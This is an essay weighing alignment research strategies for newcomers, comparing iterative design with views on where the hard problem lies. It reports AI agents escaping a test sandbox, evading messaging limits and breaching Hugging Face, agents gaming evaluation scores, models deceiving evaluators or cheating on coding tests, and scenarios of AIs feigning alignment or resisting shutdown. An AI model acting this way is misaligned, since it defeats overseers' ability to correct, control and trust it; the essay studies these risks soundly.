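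The model leaves out the possibility that iterable work does harm. If RLHF makes dangerous problems harder to see, a year spent improving it might reduce the chance of survival in hard worlds by, say, 0.0005. With the first set of probabilities, the average gain falls from 0.00035 to 0.00025, so the work is still useful. With the second set, it becomes a loss of 0.00008, and taking the year off would be better. A mentor who shares Wentworth's opinion of RLHF therefore has a reason to steer newcomers away from it, even if those newcomers have no hope of progress on the hard part. This reason doesn't apply to iterable work that makes problems easier to see.

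### One critical try, with practice beforehand

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people get only one critical try at alignment, but says that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. A person's first parachute jump has to work, for example, but the manufacturer can drop hundreds of parachutes with weights attached beforehand.

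Those drops are informative because a weight falls much as a person does. The main disagreement is whether researchers can learn as much about a far more capable AI from experiments on today's models. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually under continuous training, so each system would be a reasonable guide to the next. People who expect a sharp left turn think the resemblance will end abruptly. Christiano also thinks researchers can study deceptive AI before a dangerous one exists, by investigating how a model might come to change its behavior to look aligned.

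He concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late, and that experiments won't clearly show which comparisons with future systems are valid. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less. If he is right, a researcher can learn a lot from work that allows trial and error, but a company may ignore what the researcher learns.

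A researcher can work on hard cases without being pessimistic about the others. Christiano concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but thinks that much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier worlds. He also warns people who think the situation is hopeless against betting on one particular way that alignment might be easy, since they would probably pick the wrong one. The same warning applies to newcomers who plan only for hard worlds, because they have to guess what will make those worlds hard.

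### Harms's careful project

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), the alignment researcher Max Harms disputes Wentworth's confidence. Harms had proposed training an AI to be corrigible above all else, and Wentworth had cited his own 2022 essay as a reason why this couldn't work with present methods. Harms replied by imagining a very careful project. Its AI, Yunna, is about as capable as a team of a thousand very intelligent people, and already behaves corrigibly in conditions like those of its training. It thinks in language that people can read, specialists examine its internal workings, and it answers to one wise and cautious person. Harms asks whether such a project could move step by step from this imperfect corrigibility to true corrigibility.

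Harms and Wentworth both think trial and error would probably fail, but they disagree about whether anyone can know that it would. Harms says that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless. He groups Wentworth's reasons into three dangers and roughly guesses how likely each is to cause disaster: 25 percent for a sudden jump in capabilities, 50 percent for deception or hidden problems, and 70 percent for confusion about what corrigibility is and how to measure it. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is about 11 percent (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3).

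He describes this as thinking out loud, and the estimate is sensitive to his assumptions. The chance of success would be higher, up to 30 percent, if the dangers tended to occur together, and lower if he has overlooked one. He also assumes no politics or competition between companies, so 11 percent is far too optimistic for a project racing a rival. Still, even a few percent would make Wentworth's near-certainty look too strong.

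Harms expected Yunna to search its own mind for schemes and report them, because training would reward this. Wentworth objected that training can reward only what people observe, so it would reward Yunna for text that sounds like such a search, which may be easier to produce than actually searching. He added that today's models, like people, often settle on an answer and then invent a story about how they reached it.

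Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A student who solves one equation might be cheating or copying a simple rule. If the student then solves harder ones alone and explains the principles in an essay, each success is some evidence that they understand. Harms admitted that an AI that knows people are watching is harder to test than a student, but thought testers could sometimes make it believe it was unobserved.

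Wentworth replied that this reasoning rarely works in practice. When people can't observe what they care about, they measure something else and are usually wrong about how the two are related, so they would often do better to ignore the measurement. He thinks fields escape this problem only if they have some other check, such as customers who can recognize a faulty product, and that fields without one mostly make no progress or fake it. He is right that a bad measure can be worse than none, as cardiologists discovered with heart drugs. But researchers can test a measure on cases where they already know the answer, so they don't have to ignore measures in general.

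### Making hidden problems visible

This suggests that both sides can support work that makes problems possible to iterate on. A reader of Wentworth's 2022 essay observed that researchers can often restate a problem so that they can iterate on it, as when ELK became a game of proposed solutions and counterexamples. Wentworth agreed that making hard-to-see problems visible enough to iterate on is one of the main ways forward, and called this the central reason that interpretability is so valuable.

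Another reader distinguished two kinds of iteration. Developers can fix the problems that appear when people use their products, or they can practice on test beds, which are systems researchers have built to have a particular failure. The first kind would not reveal the problem with the fusion generator, because the generator never goes wrong in ordinary use. A test bed could have revealed it, but only if its builders had thought of bombs.

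Error seeding, a method from software engineering, shows both the value and the limits of this approach. Suppose a team trains a model with 20 hidden flaws and asks auditors who don't know what they are to look for problems. The auditors find 16 of them, or 80 percent, along with 8 flaws that nobody planted. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the model had about 10 unplanned flaws (8 / 0.8), so the team can estimate that about 2 remain undiscovered. That estimate is too low if real flaws are harder to find than planted ones, as Wentworth would expect, especially after training that rewards a model for looking good.

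A newcomer could run a small version of this experiment within months. The work would be tractable and would also address the central worry of people who say trial and error will fail.

### Automated researchers on ten measurable problems

Iterative design has since become much easier for problems people can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the job of reducing ten common failures in small open models. The failures included deception, flattery, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking (satisfying a stand-in for a goal instead of the goal itself).

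Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their findings. An agent proposed a training method and had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to apply it. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. The score was based on how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed, averaged so that a method got no credit if it failed to improve on even one test. Chen and colleagues kept one further test for each failure hidden from the agents.

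Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 96 percent of the gap for reward hacking, 82 percent for deception, 67 percent for disguised harmful requests, 41 percent for power seeking and 26 percent for flattery. The top method for each failure also did better than the untrained model on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized a single test, the improvement didn't generalize. These results are a small demonstration of Wentworth's point about measurement, and of how using several different measures at once can reduce the problem.

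The comparison with people is weaker. The agents' best methods beat all 30 ideas that 28 experienced researchers had submitted, but those researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. More strikingly, the agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

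The study also includes problems that a check can miss. Methods had to preserve general ability, but the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed because the check's samples were too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), mostly by agents that ran the same method again in the hope of a lucky score. None of the cheating methods became a reported result, but the figure includes only cheating that the monitor could recognize, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation.

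The study's largest limit is its choice of problems. It covers failures that already have public tests, which Chen and colleagues contrast with problems that are hard to supervise, such as ELK. They say an agent has nothing to improve against when a failure is new, is rare, or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. Some failures may also appear only during tasks that last days, which would make each round of testing slow.

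Both sides can therefore find support in these results. Trial and error works on alignment failures that people can see, at least in small models, which is a reason to give easy and middle worlds more weight. The results also support Wentworth's view that such work will happen without a newcomer's help. In the invented model, suppose agents do most of the measurable work, so a person's year of iterable work is worth a tenth as much. With the first set of probabilities, the gain in hard worlds needed for a year on the hard part to match a year of iterable work falls from 0.00175 to 0.000175. If someone also responds to the results by cutting the probability of hard worlds from 0.2 to 0.1 and adding the difference to easy ones, the required gain rises again, but only to 0.00036. On these figures, the study strengthens the case for working on the hard part, mainly because iterable work becomes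 a less valuable alternative.

Chen and colleagues suggest another alternative, in which people choose or build the tests and agents search for methods that do well on them. A newcomer who builds a good test for a failure that nobody can yet measure would give the agents something to work on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The year's most serious incident shows what can happen when a company sees part of a problem and doesn't act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents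 hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported, from OpenAI's own account, that the company didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

This is weaker support than it first seems for Wentworth's claim that people tend to discover hidden problems only after a disaster, because the problem wasn't entirely hidden. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents had begun trying to escape their isolated test environment in May and had reached the internet by May 26. They were also getting around restrictions on messaging one another. About six weeks before the attack, an internal team noticed that the agents had reached the internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

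This fits Christiano's view that the institutional problem is harder than the scientific one. The experiment produced the information a cautious developer would have wanted, and a company with different procedures might have stopped the tests in May. Hugging Face detected the attack, which also shows that one organization can notice a failure that another's checks missed.

The case supports only limited conclusions, for three reasons. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see how far the models could go, so the agents' behavior is weaker evidence of how products behave with the safeguards on. The agents had instructions to find and exploit vulnerabilities, so they weren't concealing a wish to hack. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, examined only July 7 to 13 at OpenAI's request, so, as Fortune notes, the full account of what came before and after is OpenAI's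 own.

People who expect trial and error to work and those who expect it to fail could both have predicted a breach like this one, but they make different predictions about the next few years. If Christiano is right, better monitoring and quicker responses should let developers catch a growing share of such failures before anyone outside is harmed. If Wentworth is right, developers will train away the behavior that alerted them in May, and later failures will come with fewer warnings. A newcomer could keep a record of incidents as companies disclose them, noting whether there was a warning, how long before the harm it came, and who noticed it first. The record would make trial and error look worse than it is unless companies also disclosed the failures they caught in time.

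## Do senior theorists agree on where the hard part lies?

If trial and error may fail, researchers have to decide in advance which difficulty to prepare for. Senior researchers disagree about which one, and most of them describe problems that nobody has yet seen in full in a real system. A newcomer therefore can't choose between their views by checking which problems have turned up so far.

### The sharp left turn

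Soares thinks the hard part is the sharp left turn. He expects some team to train a system that masters fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training for its most impressive feats, much as humans reached the moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. He predicts that the system's good behavior will prove shallow just as it gains these abilities.

He expects this because good reasoning helps with almost any goal, so very different kinds of training push a system toward the same reasoning skills. Nothing comparable pushes it toward the goals its designers had in mind. Better planning also works against some of the behavior they trained, such as accepting shutdown, because being shut down gets in the way of almost any goal.

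Soares concludes that aiming an AI at anything at all is harder than choosing where to aim it. His example is an AI that must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. The task raises no deep moral question, but the AI must be very capable to copy the cells, and its designers must be able to direct it and get it to stop. The researcher Matthew Barnett later questioned whether MIRI had always considered aiming the harder problem.

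He also says he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his picture, or if AI passed certain levels of ability with no sharp left turn, though he can't specify those levels beforehand. Good answers to moral questions from language models would not persuade him. He admits that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view will probably go on doubting it until it is too late.

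Soares's main evidence, like Yudkowsky's, is the case of evolution and contraception. In a comment, Quintin Pope argued that training an AI is more like raising a person than like evolution. Evolution shaped how people learn and what they find rewarding, but it did not directly train anyone's values. It also produced the human species only once, whereas billions of people have grown up with different experiences. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't get rid of them if they became vastly more powerful. Pope conceded that people cover only a small range of possible minds, so his comparison weakens Soares's evidence more than it supports the opposite conclusion.

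### Soares's marks for other people's plans

In July 2022, Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, went through the research programs he knew. For each one, he asked whether it would help with the sharp left turn if it succeeded, which is a different question from whether it would succeed. A footnote gives his rough count:

- About three approaches supported by MIRI attack a piece of the problem. They include work by Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, but he thought that progress at the current rate would take a century.
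- Wentworth's work on natural abstraction could help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations. Interpretability might too, if researchers aimed much higher.
- Current interpretability and Stuart Armstrong's "concept extrapolation", which tries to update an AI's goals sensibly when its picture of the world changes, might add a little safety if other research solved the main problem.
- At least nine approaches assume the problem away or try to go around it.

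One of the nine was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were planning to deceive anyone. Soares replied that truthfulness has to survive the turn like any other goal. He thought nobody knew how to make an AI reliably pursue even a simple physical goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible, and truth is much harder to define than diamond.

He put ELK among the nine as well, for two reasons. An AI may gain abilities by some route other than its training, as people gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes, and developers may then be unable to correct it by further training. The tool that reads the AI's concepts may also fail to keep up as those concepts develop. He compared this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. The scanners might understand sight and hunger in apes very well, then find their tools useless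 when humans began to think about abstract mathematics. If the reading tool did keep up, it would itself be a powerful mind, and it would have to stay honest through the turn.

The MATS mentor Vivek Hebbar suggested that with the right objective, every step of training would make a system both more capable and better aligned. Soares answered that this assumes all the system's ability comes from training. He doubted the main hypothesis of Wentworth's program but judged the program more kindly, because its success would let people identify the concepts of even an alien mind.

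Soares would have been more hopeful about a hundred largely unrelated agendas, even if he expected each one to fail. Instead he saw most of the field's working hours going to something other than the hard part, and feared "death by problem not assailed". He also disclosed that MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, nearly everyone he saw as doing new work that would help if it succeeded. This could mean that MIRI was good at spotting such work, or that Soares and MIRI's funding decisions shared the same blind spots.

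His own ranking changed quickly. In 2022 he counted political cooperation and enhancing human intelligence among the ways around the problem. He thought global coordination couldn't be done, though he endorsed people's attempts to prove him wrong, and he doubted there was time to enhance human intelligence. Within 18 months he ranked both ahead of alignment research. A newcomer who dismissed those two options in 2022 because of his list would have dismissed what he now recommends.

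### What the people he judged replied

Soares wrote most of his verdicts as conversations with imaginary versions of other researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. One reader said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of paraphrases instead of what people had written. Soares said Wentworth had turned to a particular project, but Wentworth replied that he had never spent much time on it. Soares quoted Armstrong directly, but Armstrong still thought Soares had mistaken a minor part of his method for its main idea.

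Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked on truthful AI, said that he and his co-authors never meant it to solve the hard part. He agreed that he had chosen not to work on the hard part, but did not accept that he had missed the point. He couldn't yet see the hard part clearly, and feared that a direct attempt would produce work he would later think irrelevant. He preferred to build up related knowledge and return to the central problem from time to time. He compared this to Grothendieck's "rising sea", in which mathematicians gradually develop general theory until a problem becomes easy to solve. He still wanted many people to spend a little time trying to understand the central problems, even if they then went back to more limited work.

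Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo disagree with Soares mostly about what will happen. Shah readily agreed that if the sharp left turn came as Soares described it, his own approaches wouldn't help much unless they succeeded wildly. But he thought the turn was unlikely, so he was working on the situations he did expect, mainly by strengthening people's ability to detect problems in an AI's results and reasoning. He also said he cared a lot about finding out how likely the turn was, which a newcomer could investigate. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20 percent and wanted more people to work on cases where alignment is hard.

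### Each side calls the other vague

Soares complained that when he asked how people would deal with the turn, they gave him reasons for optimism instead of a method. Christiano made nearly the same complaint about Soares, commenting that Soares's intuition about the hard part had not yet been tested much against reality or formal reasoning and was too imprecise to guide anyone's choice of research.

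Christiano described how ARC handles the same worry. Its researchers write down specific ways an AI could become capable far outside its training, such as learning a model of cause and effect that holds everywhere, following longer chains of valid deduction, or continuing to learn by trial and error after its release. They then ask whether a proposed alignment method would keep working in each case. Christiano had found real problems this way but nothing he considered fatal, and he wanted Soares to describe the thinking inside an AI that would defeat ELK. He conceded that Soares could reasonably call ARC's own hopes for ELK too vague to engage with.

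Wentworth objected that this method assumes that stating the problem concretely is not itself the hard part. He thought that if many plans run into obstacles that feel alike, researchers should act on the pattern before they can define it. He compared Christiano's attitude to claiming to have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a large trial has finished.

Christiano answered that a difficulty could be concrete without being formal, as long as someone could give examples of it and show how each makes a particular plan fail. The plans he knew failed in more basic ways that he could describe. He knew of none that avoided those failures and then failed for a reason people could describe only as a sharp left turn, so he doubted that anyone had found the turn by noticing a pattern. He compared himself to a cryptographer who is trying to stop attackers from intercepting messages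 and hears from a skeptic that the real difficulty is that security is hard. Wentworth seems to have accepted much of this, though he still thought Christiano's method ignored useful evidence.

Another commenter suggested that Christiano wanted concrete problems while Soares and Yudkowsky wanted concrete solutions. Christiano disagreed, because ARC was writing actual algorithms meant to solve ELK and then looking for cases that broke them. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky were vague about everything. He expected them to reply that he was concrete only about the parts that don't matter and kept pushing the real difficulty into the parts where he was still vague.

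I expect Christiano's complaint to matter more to a beginner, who can't start on a difficulty until somebody describes a case of it. But Soares may still be right, since people can sense that something is missing before they can say what it is. Propose-and-break exercises could partly test this. If players found a plan that survived every other objection and then failed at the turn in a way they could spell out, Christiano would have the example he asked for.

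### Not knowing what minds are

Wentworth thinks the hard part is our poor understanding of agents. In *The Plan*, the first statement of his program, he lists questions that he thinks nobody knows how to frame, such as whether a bacterium has goals, what kind of thing human values are, and what a trained network wants and how that differs from its training objective. Until researchers can answer such questions, he expects repeatedly improving on today's measures of alignment to be like trying to reach the moon by extending the range of gliders.

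Wentworth also thought that MIRI, his nearest ally, had mostly asked the wrong questions. MIRI had studied how an AI could trust a copy or successor of itself, using models of systems that prove theorems about one another. He would have started with evolution, because organisms also make imperfect copies of themselves and a theory about them could be checked against biology. Two mentors who both tell a newcomer to work on the hard part could therefore assign quite different work.

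In *The Plan*, Wentworth expected the field to settle its basic questions and tools within about five years. *The Plan − 2025 Update* still describes the next step as wide open. One question it raises is why so many technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to charts of software dependencies, use boxes joined by lines. One reader doubted that concepts such as love and humor are natural for minds unlike ours. If they aren't, Wentworth could be right that energy is a natural concept for describing a gas and still not find human values inside an AI.

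Benson-Tilsen thinks that existing concepts miss much about minds and that people don't yet know what values are. A reader of *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* suggested that he debate a theorist, such as Wentworth, who might be more hopeful about current work on agents. He was willing, but said he didn't know whether they disagreed. Differences in how theorists use words may explain some of their apparent disagreement and some of their apparent agreement.

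Steven Byrnes studies AI that would learn roughly the way a brain does. According to *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, his central claim is that such systems will have explicit reward functions, and that alignment depends critically on how people design those functions. He doesn't regard today's language models as AGI. Responding to Soares, he wrote that he pictures perhaps millions of small sharp left turns rather than a single one. In his view, whenever the AI learns something important, such as that it is a program running on a computer, its abilities almost certainly improve and its alignment may break.

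### Useful techniques that won't be enough

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought the hard part was aligning superintelligent systems. He argued that the techniques people had proposed would not solve all the problems, even if researchers combined them all and overcame every practical obstacle. Even perfect interpretability, which would give people the best possible explanation of everything a network did, wouldn't help if the network relied on concepts too complicated or alien for anyone to understand. Developers could insist on AI that uses only understandable concepts, but their systems would then be weaker than those of less careful competitors.

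He still thought people should improve these techniques. They might be good enough for slightly superhuman systems that could then help with alignment research, they might become part of a better plan, or the concepts inside real networks might happen to be convenient. Good ideas also need people who can make them work, and he thought he should probably do applied work himself while theorists looked for better ideas. But he wanted people to remember the techniques' limits. In his view, researchers often slide between saying a technique is useful and saying it might work on its own, at least for weaker systems, while playing down flaws that might appear only in stronger ones.

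His advice suits someone who lacks the background for theory, because they can do tractable work without pretending that it solves the hard part. But the advice depends on somebody else finding the better ideas, and he expected theorists to make a good deal of progress within a year or two.

### Two laboratory researchers

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team (Transformer, *No, alignment isn't solved*). In 2022, Soares criticized him for hoping to find a training method that would produce capable, aligned systems. Soares thought this merely restated the problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger calls current models pretty well aligned but says that developers have hardly met the difficult versions of the problem.

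One is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers. People can still read what today's models do and recognize mistakes, and Hubinger thinks they will lose this check when the work becomes too complex to follow. The others concern inner alignment. At the start of 2024, he had estimated how likely three sources of misalignment were to prove catastrophic:

- Training a model only to predict text makes it misaligned: 5 to 10 percent, which he has since cut to between 1 and 5 percent.
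- Further training brings out a misaligned character that the model has learned to imitate: 10 to 15 percent.
- Training on long tasks that influence the world produces an agent with its own lasting goals: 20 to 25 percent.

If these are independent, the midpoints of the original figures imply about a 37 percent chance that at least one proves catastrophic (1 − 0.925 × 0.875 × 0.775). The lower figure for text prediction reduces that only to about 34 percent.

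Hubinger worries most about the last danger. Suppose a company trains an AI to run a business profitably for years. The task rewards gaining money and influence, and may produce an agent that plans for the long term. If the agent's goals differ from the company's, it has a reason to act aligned so that training won't change them. Once it behaves perfectly, training has nothing to correct, so its goals can stay wrong. When Hubinger wrote this in November 2025, he thought companies had done little training of this kind.

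Hubinger wants newcomers and AI systems to work on these problems now. He recommends interpretability, because a more capable model may get better at acting aligned without getting better at hiding its thoughts about the act. He also recommends "model organisms", which are test beds for known kinds of misalignment. He supports using AI to automate alignment research but doesn't want to leave the hard parts to it. He argues that people who have never worked on those parts won't know what to ask for, and that humans may have to solve some of them before they can trust the automated researcher.

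Jan Leike has long put more hope in automation. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from his time at OpenAI, covers the company's four-year plan to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI researcher and have it solve the rest of alignment. Under this plan, the hard part for people is building that researcher and knowing whether to trust its work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* warns that judging the research could be an obstacle even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

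By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic, where he and Hubinger had seen much of the same evidence. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, recalls that nobody could be sure alignment would hold as developers used more reinforcement learning, and lists worrying behavior in early models trained with a lot of it. For example, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests. He still says the problem increasingly looks solvable. Hubinger doesn't exactly contradict him, but thinks the misalignment seen so far was the easy kind because people could detect it.

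### The claims side by side

Only Soares says outright what would change his mind, so the other entries in the fourth column are inferences from each researcher's argument. The last column gives each researcher's advice or, if they offer none, the work that follows from their claim.

| Researcher | Where the hard part lies | Main assumption | What would count against it | What a newcomer would do |
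|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Keeping an AI aimed at any goal as its abilities leap | Abilities spread to new areas and alignment doesn't | Very capable AI with no sharp left turn | Attack the problem directly (his 2022 advice) |
| Wentworth | Understanding agency and the insides of trained networks | Different minds form similar concepts | Networks trained on the same world learn unrelated concepts | Work on abstraction, where many plans get stuck |
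| Christiano | Finding algorithms that hold in the worst case, as in ELK | People can describe the hardest cases now | A plan that handles every case people can describe and still fails | Write an algorithm, then a case that breaks it |
| Benson-Tilsen | Saying what values are, in minds that are very large | Existing concepts miss much of what matters | A safe AGI designed with existing concepts | Preferably help stop AGI research; otherwise question the basics |
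| Shlegeris | Aligning superintelligence, for which no known technique suffices | Strong AI may use concepts people can't understand | Concepts that stay understandable as AI improves | Improve limited techniques or seek better ones, whichever suits them |
| Hubinger | Overseeing smarter systems, and training on long tasks | Long tasks produce agents with lasting goals | Much training of this kind with no hidden goals | Build model organisms; work on interpretability |
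| Leike | Building an AI researcher that people can trust | People can judge its research | Convincing but wrong research that nobody catches | Help build and check such researchers |
| Byrnes | Designing the reward function of a brain-like AI | AGI will learn much as brains do | AGI that needs no explicit reward function | Study reward functions and human social instincts |

### What the disagreement means for a mentee

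If each of these eight people were claiming that the main difficulty lies in a different place and nowhere else, at most one could be right, and their average chance of being right would be at most 12.5 percent. A mentee with no independent reason to prefer their mentor's claim should therefore not be confident in it.

But some of the claims fit together. Soares thought that natural abstraction, if it worked, would solve a big part of his problem, and ELK was meant to help expose agents with hidden goals like the one Hubinger describes. A mentee can reasonably be more confident that their mentor has found a difficulty that a plan must deal with than that the mentor has found the hard part, and the weaker claim may be enough for choosing a first project.

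Other claims do conflict. Wentworth expects a strong AI to share many of our concepts, but Shlegeris thought it likely that some of its concepts would be beyond us. A mentee has to take at least a provisional position on this to choose between abstraction and a method that doesn't require people to understand the AI.

For the field, the disagreement is a reason to spread newcomers across several problems, as Soares's wish for a hundred unrelated agendas implies. That makes each mentee's strengths more important. A mentee who can't tell which of two claims about the hard part is right does better to choose the one where they can make progress.

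### The worry that most of them share

Most of the eight worry that good behavior in weak systems, where people can check it, may not carry over to strong ones. Soares puts this most dramatically. Wentworth expects present measures of alignment to stop working, Shlegeris expects some flaws to appear only in very capable systems, and Hubinger wants training methods people can trust when they can no longer check the result. Christiano doubts Soares's "sharp left turn" but tests his methods against AI that becomes capable in unfamiliar ways. UK AISI warns that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting, for instance if its inputs change or human oversight fails.

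This agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent opinions would be. Hubinger thanks both Leike and Shlegeris for discussing his essay with him, and Christiano says he has been around MIRI for a long time. People who don't share the worry are also less likely to become alignment theorists. The shared claim is still the best supported in this comparison, because people who disagree about how AI works and how quickly it will improve have all found some version of it plausible.

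The evidence from current models doesn't settle whether the worry is justified. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. A critic replied that companies will keep training away whatever misalignment they can see, so their models will look aligned whether or not they are. The other side accepted that observed and actual alignment can differ but thought the gap had limits. Soares had predicted in 2022 that such measures would improve and give false comfort, so we can't use the improvement to decide between his view and a more hopeful one. A commenter on Hubinger's essay thought the evidence did favor the hopeful view, since today's most capable systems behave more like a crowd of people than like the ruthless optimizers that early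 pessimists expected.

A mentee could turn the shared worry into a project by training a small model to be honest on some tasks, writing down a prediction of how a larger model trained the same way will behave on unfamiliar tasks, and then testing it. Suppose the mentee gives each of the eight claims a 1/8 chance of being the right one. A project built around one claim, worth 1 if that claim is right and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.125. A project on the shared worry, worth only 0.25 but useful if any of six claims is right, has an expected value of about 0.19 (0.25 × 6/8).

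These figures are invented, and they make the shared project look better than it is, because making it concrete means taking sides again. An honesty test on two of today's models would tell Hubinger or Leike something useful. Soares would probably say that both models come before the sharp left turn, and Shlegeris that the flaws he worries about may not show up in either. The mentee can ask a mentor beforehand whether a failed prediction would change the mentor's mind about anything, and choose the models and tasks accordingly.

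## How an earlier claim about the hard part fared

Today's claims about the hard part are difficult to check, so it helps to look at how an older one fared. Before large language models, people at MIRI often gave value specification as a reason to expect alignment to be hard. Value specification means stating what humans value in a form that designers could build a machine to pursue. By 2023, language models could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly, and researchers began to argue about whether this counted against that claim.

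### The claim before language models

In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), Yudkowsky imagined trying to rescue your mother from a burning building by asking a genie to move her away from the building's center. The genie might do this by throwing her out. "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," he wrote, because you also want her alive and unhurt. He thought that a complete statement of a person's judgments must be finite but long, and that nobody could reduce it to one value such as happiness. He wrote that a genie can grant wishes safely only if it shares the wisher's values.

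Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger put the point differently in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that a superintelligence would come to understand human values but would still act on the utility function its programmers wrote when they understood those values badly. They couldn't avoid this by telling the AI to become friendly once it was clever enough, because they would have to write that instruction in code too.

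Others listed the two steps separately. The abstract of a 2015 physics talk, *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence*, gives the first challenge as specifying goals that really are beneficial and the second as creating an agent that reliably pursues them. Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task", and warned in its abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions might still not act on them.

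The fullest early account is a talk at Google, which Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrated with Mickey Mouse's broom from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey wants the broom to fill a cauldron, so he scores a full cauldron 1 and an empty one 0. The broom floods the workshop, which Soares called a fairly realistic picture of AI. He gave two reasons for the flood:

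- Mickey left out most of what he cares about. His real scores might include −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 if somebody dies.
- The broom maximizes its expected score, so it uses any spare resources to make success slightly more certain.

Suppose the broom is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full. Adding more water would make it 99.95 percent sure but flood the workshop. The broom pours because this raises its expected score by 0.0005. Under Mickey's real values, pouring lowers the expected score from 0.999 to about −9.

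Soares said the critical work lay mostly in designing a good way for AI systems to learn values, and in making sure they then pursue the objective they have learned. In a footnote to MIRI's transcript, he wrote that nobody could specify by hand what a cat looks like, but researchers had built systems that learn to recognize cats. He considered it even more hopeless to specify by hand everything people value, but thought it plausible that a system could learn the concept.

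The 2017 version of MIRI's technical agenda made the same comparison with cats. A page on Arbital, a website about alignment, described an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". The page's writer, whom Barnett takes to be Yudkowsky, thought such a function would probably solve the whole problem. As of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for one.

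### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, compared these texts with GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released that March. His argument has four steps:

1. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to moral questions and usually does what people mean, even when their words say something slightly different.
2. Because it gives its judgments openly, developers could soon ask a model like it whether any outcome is good or bad, and use the answers as an adequate "human value function". By "adequate", Barnett means about as good as an ordinary person's judgment.
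3. MIRI's researchers had said that a function like this would be hard to obtain.
4. So one part of what they called hard has turned out easier than they expected, and they should lower their estimate of how hard alignment is.

The second step depends on distinguishing between understanding values and specifying them. An AI that only understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, so its designers would have nothing to use. Specifying the values gives designers a function they can consult and build into something else. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

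Barnett also guessed that specification had looked so hard because people expected AI systems to understand ordinary language only just before they became extremely capable, leaving no time to use that understanding for alignment. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky did not expect language ability like GPT-3's or GPT-4's so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. Barnett's other evidence is weaker. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". A reader who looked up the context pointed out that the commenter was predicting how quickly one ability would follow the other, and wasn't discussing alignment.

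### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the difficulty was getting the right values into the AI's preferences, and that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about that. The complexity of wishes made this task harder and more dangerous, he argued, because the target was large and intricate and small errors would matter. He compared an AI's knowledge of human values to very smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which help even though friction in the bearings was never the main obstacle.

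He also denied that GPT-4 was good news overall. He thought it mattered more that developers were building AI with deep learning, because they can't see how such systems work. He saw a small advantage in language models, since they might think in sentences that people can read. But he would not put a model of how people talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He wanted the system to value things like accepting correction and having little impact, which he said were not human values and so were missing from the training data. A reader objected that people write about those ideas, so a model can learn what they mean.

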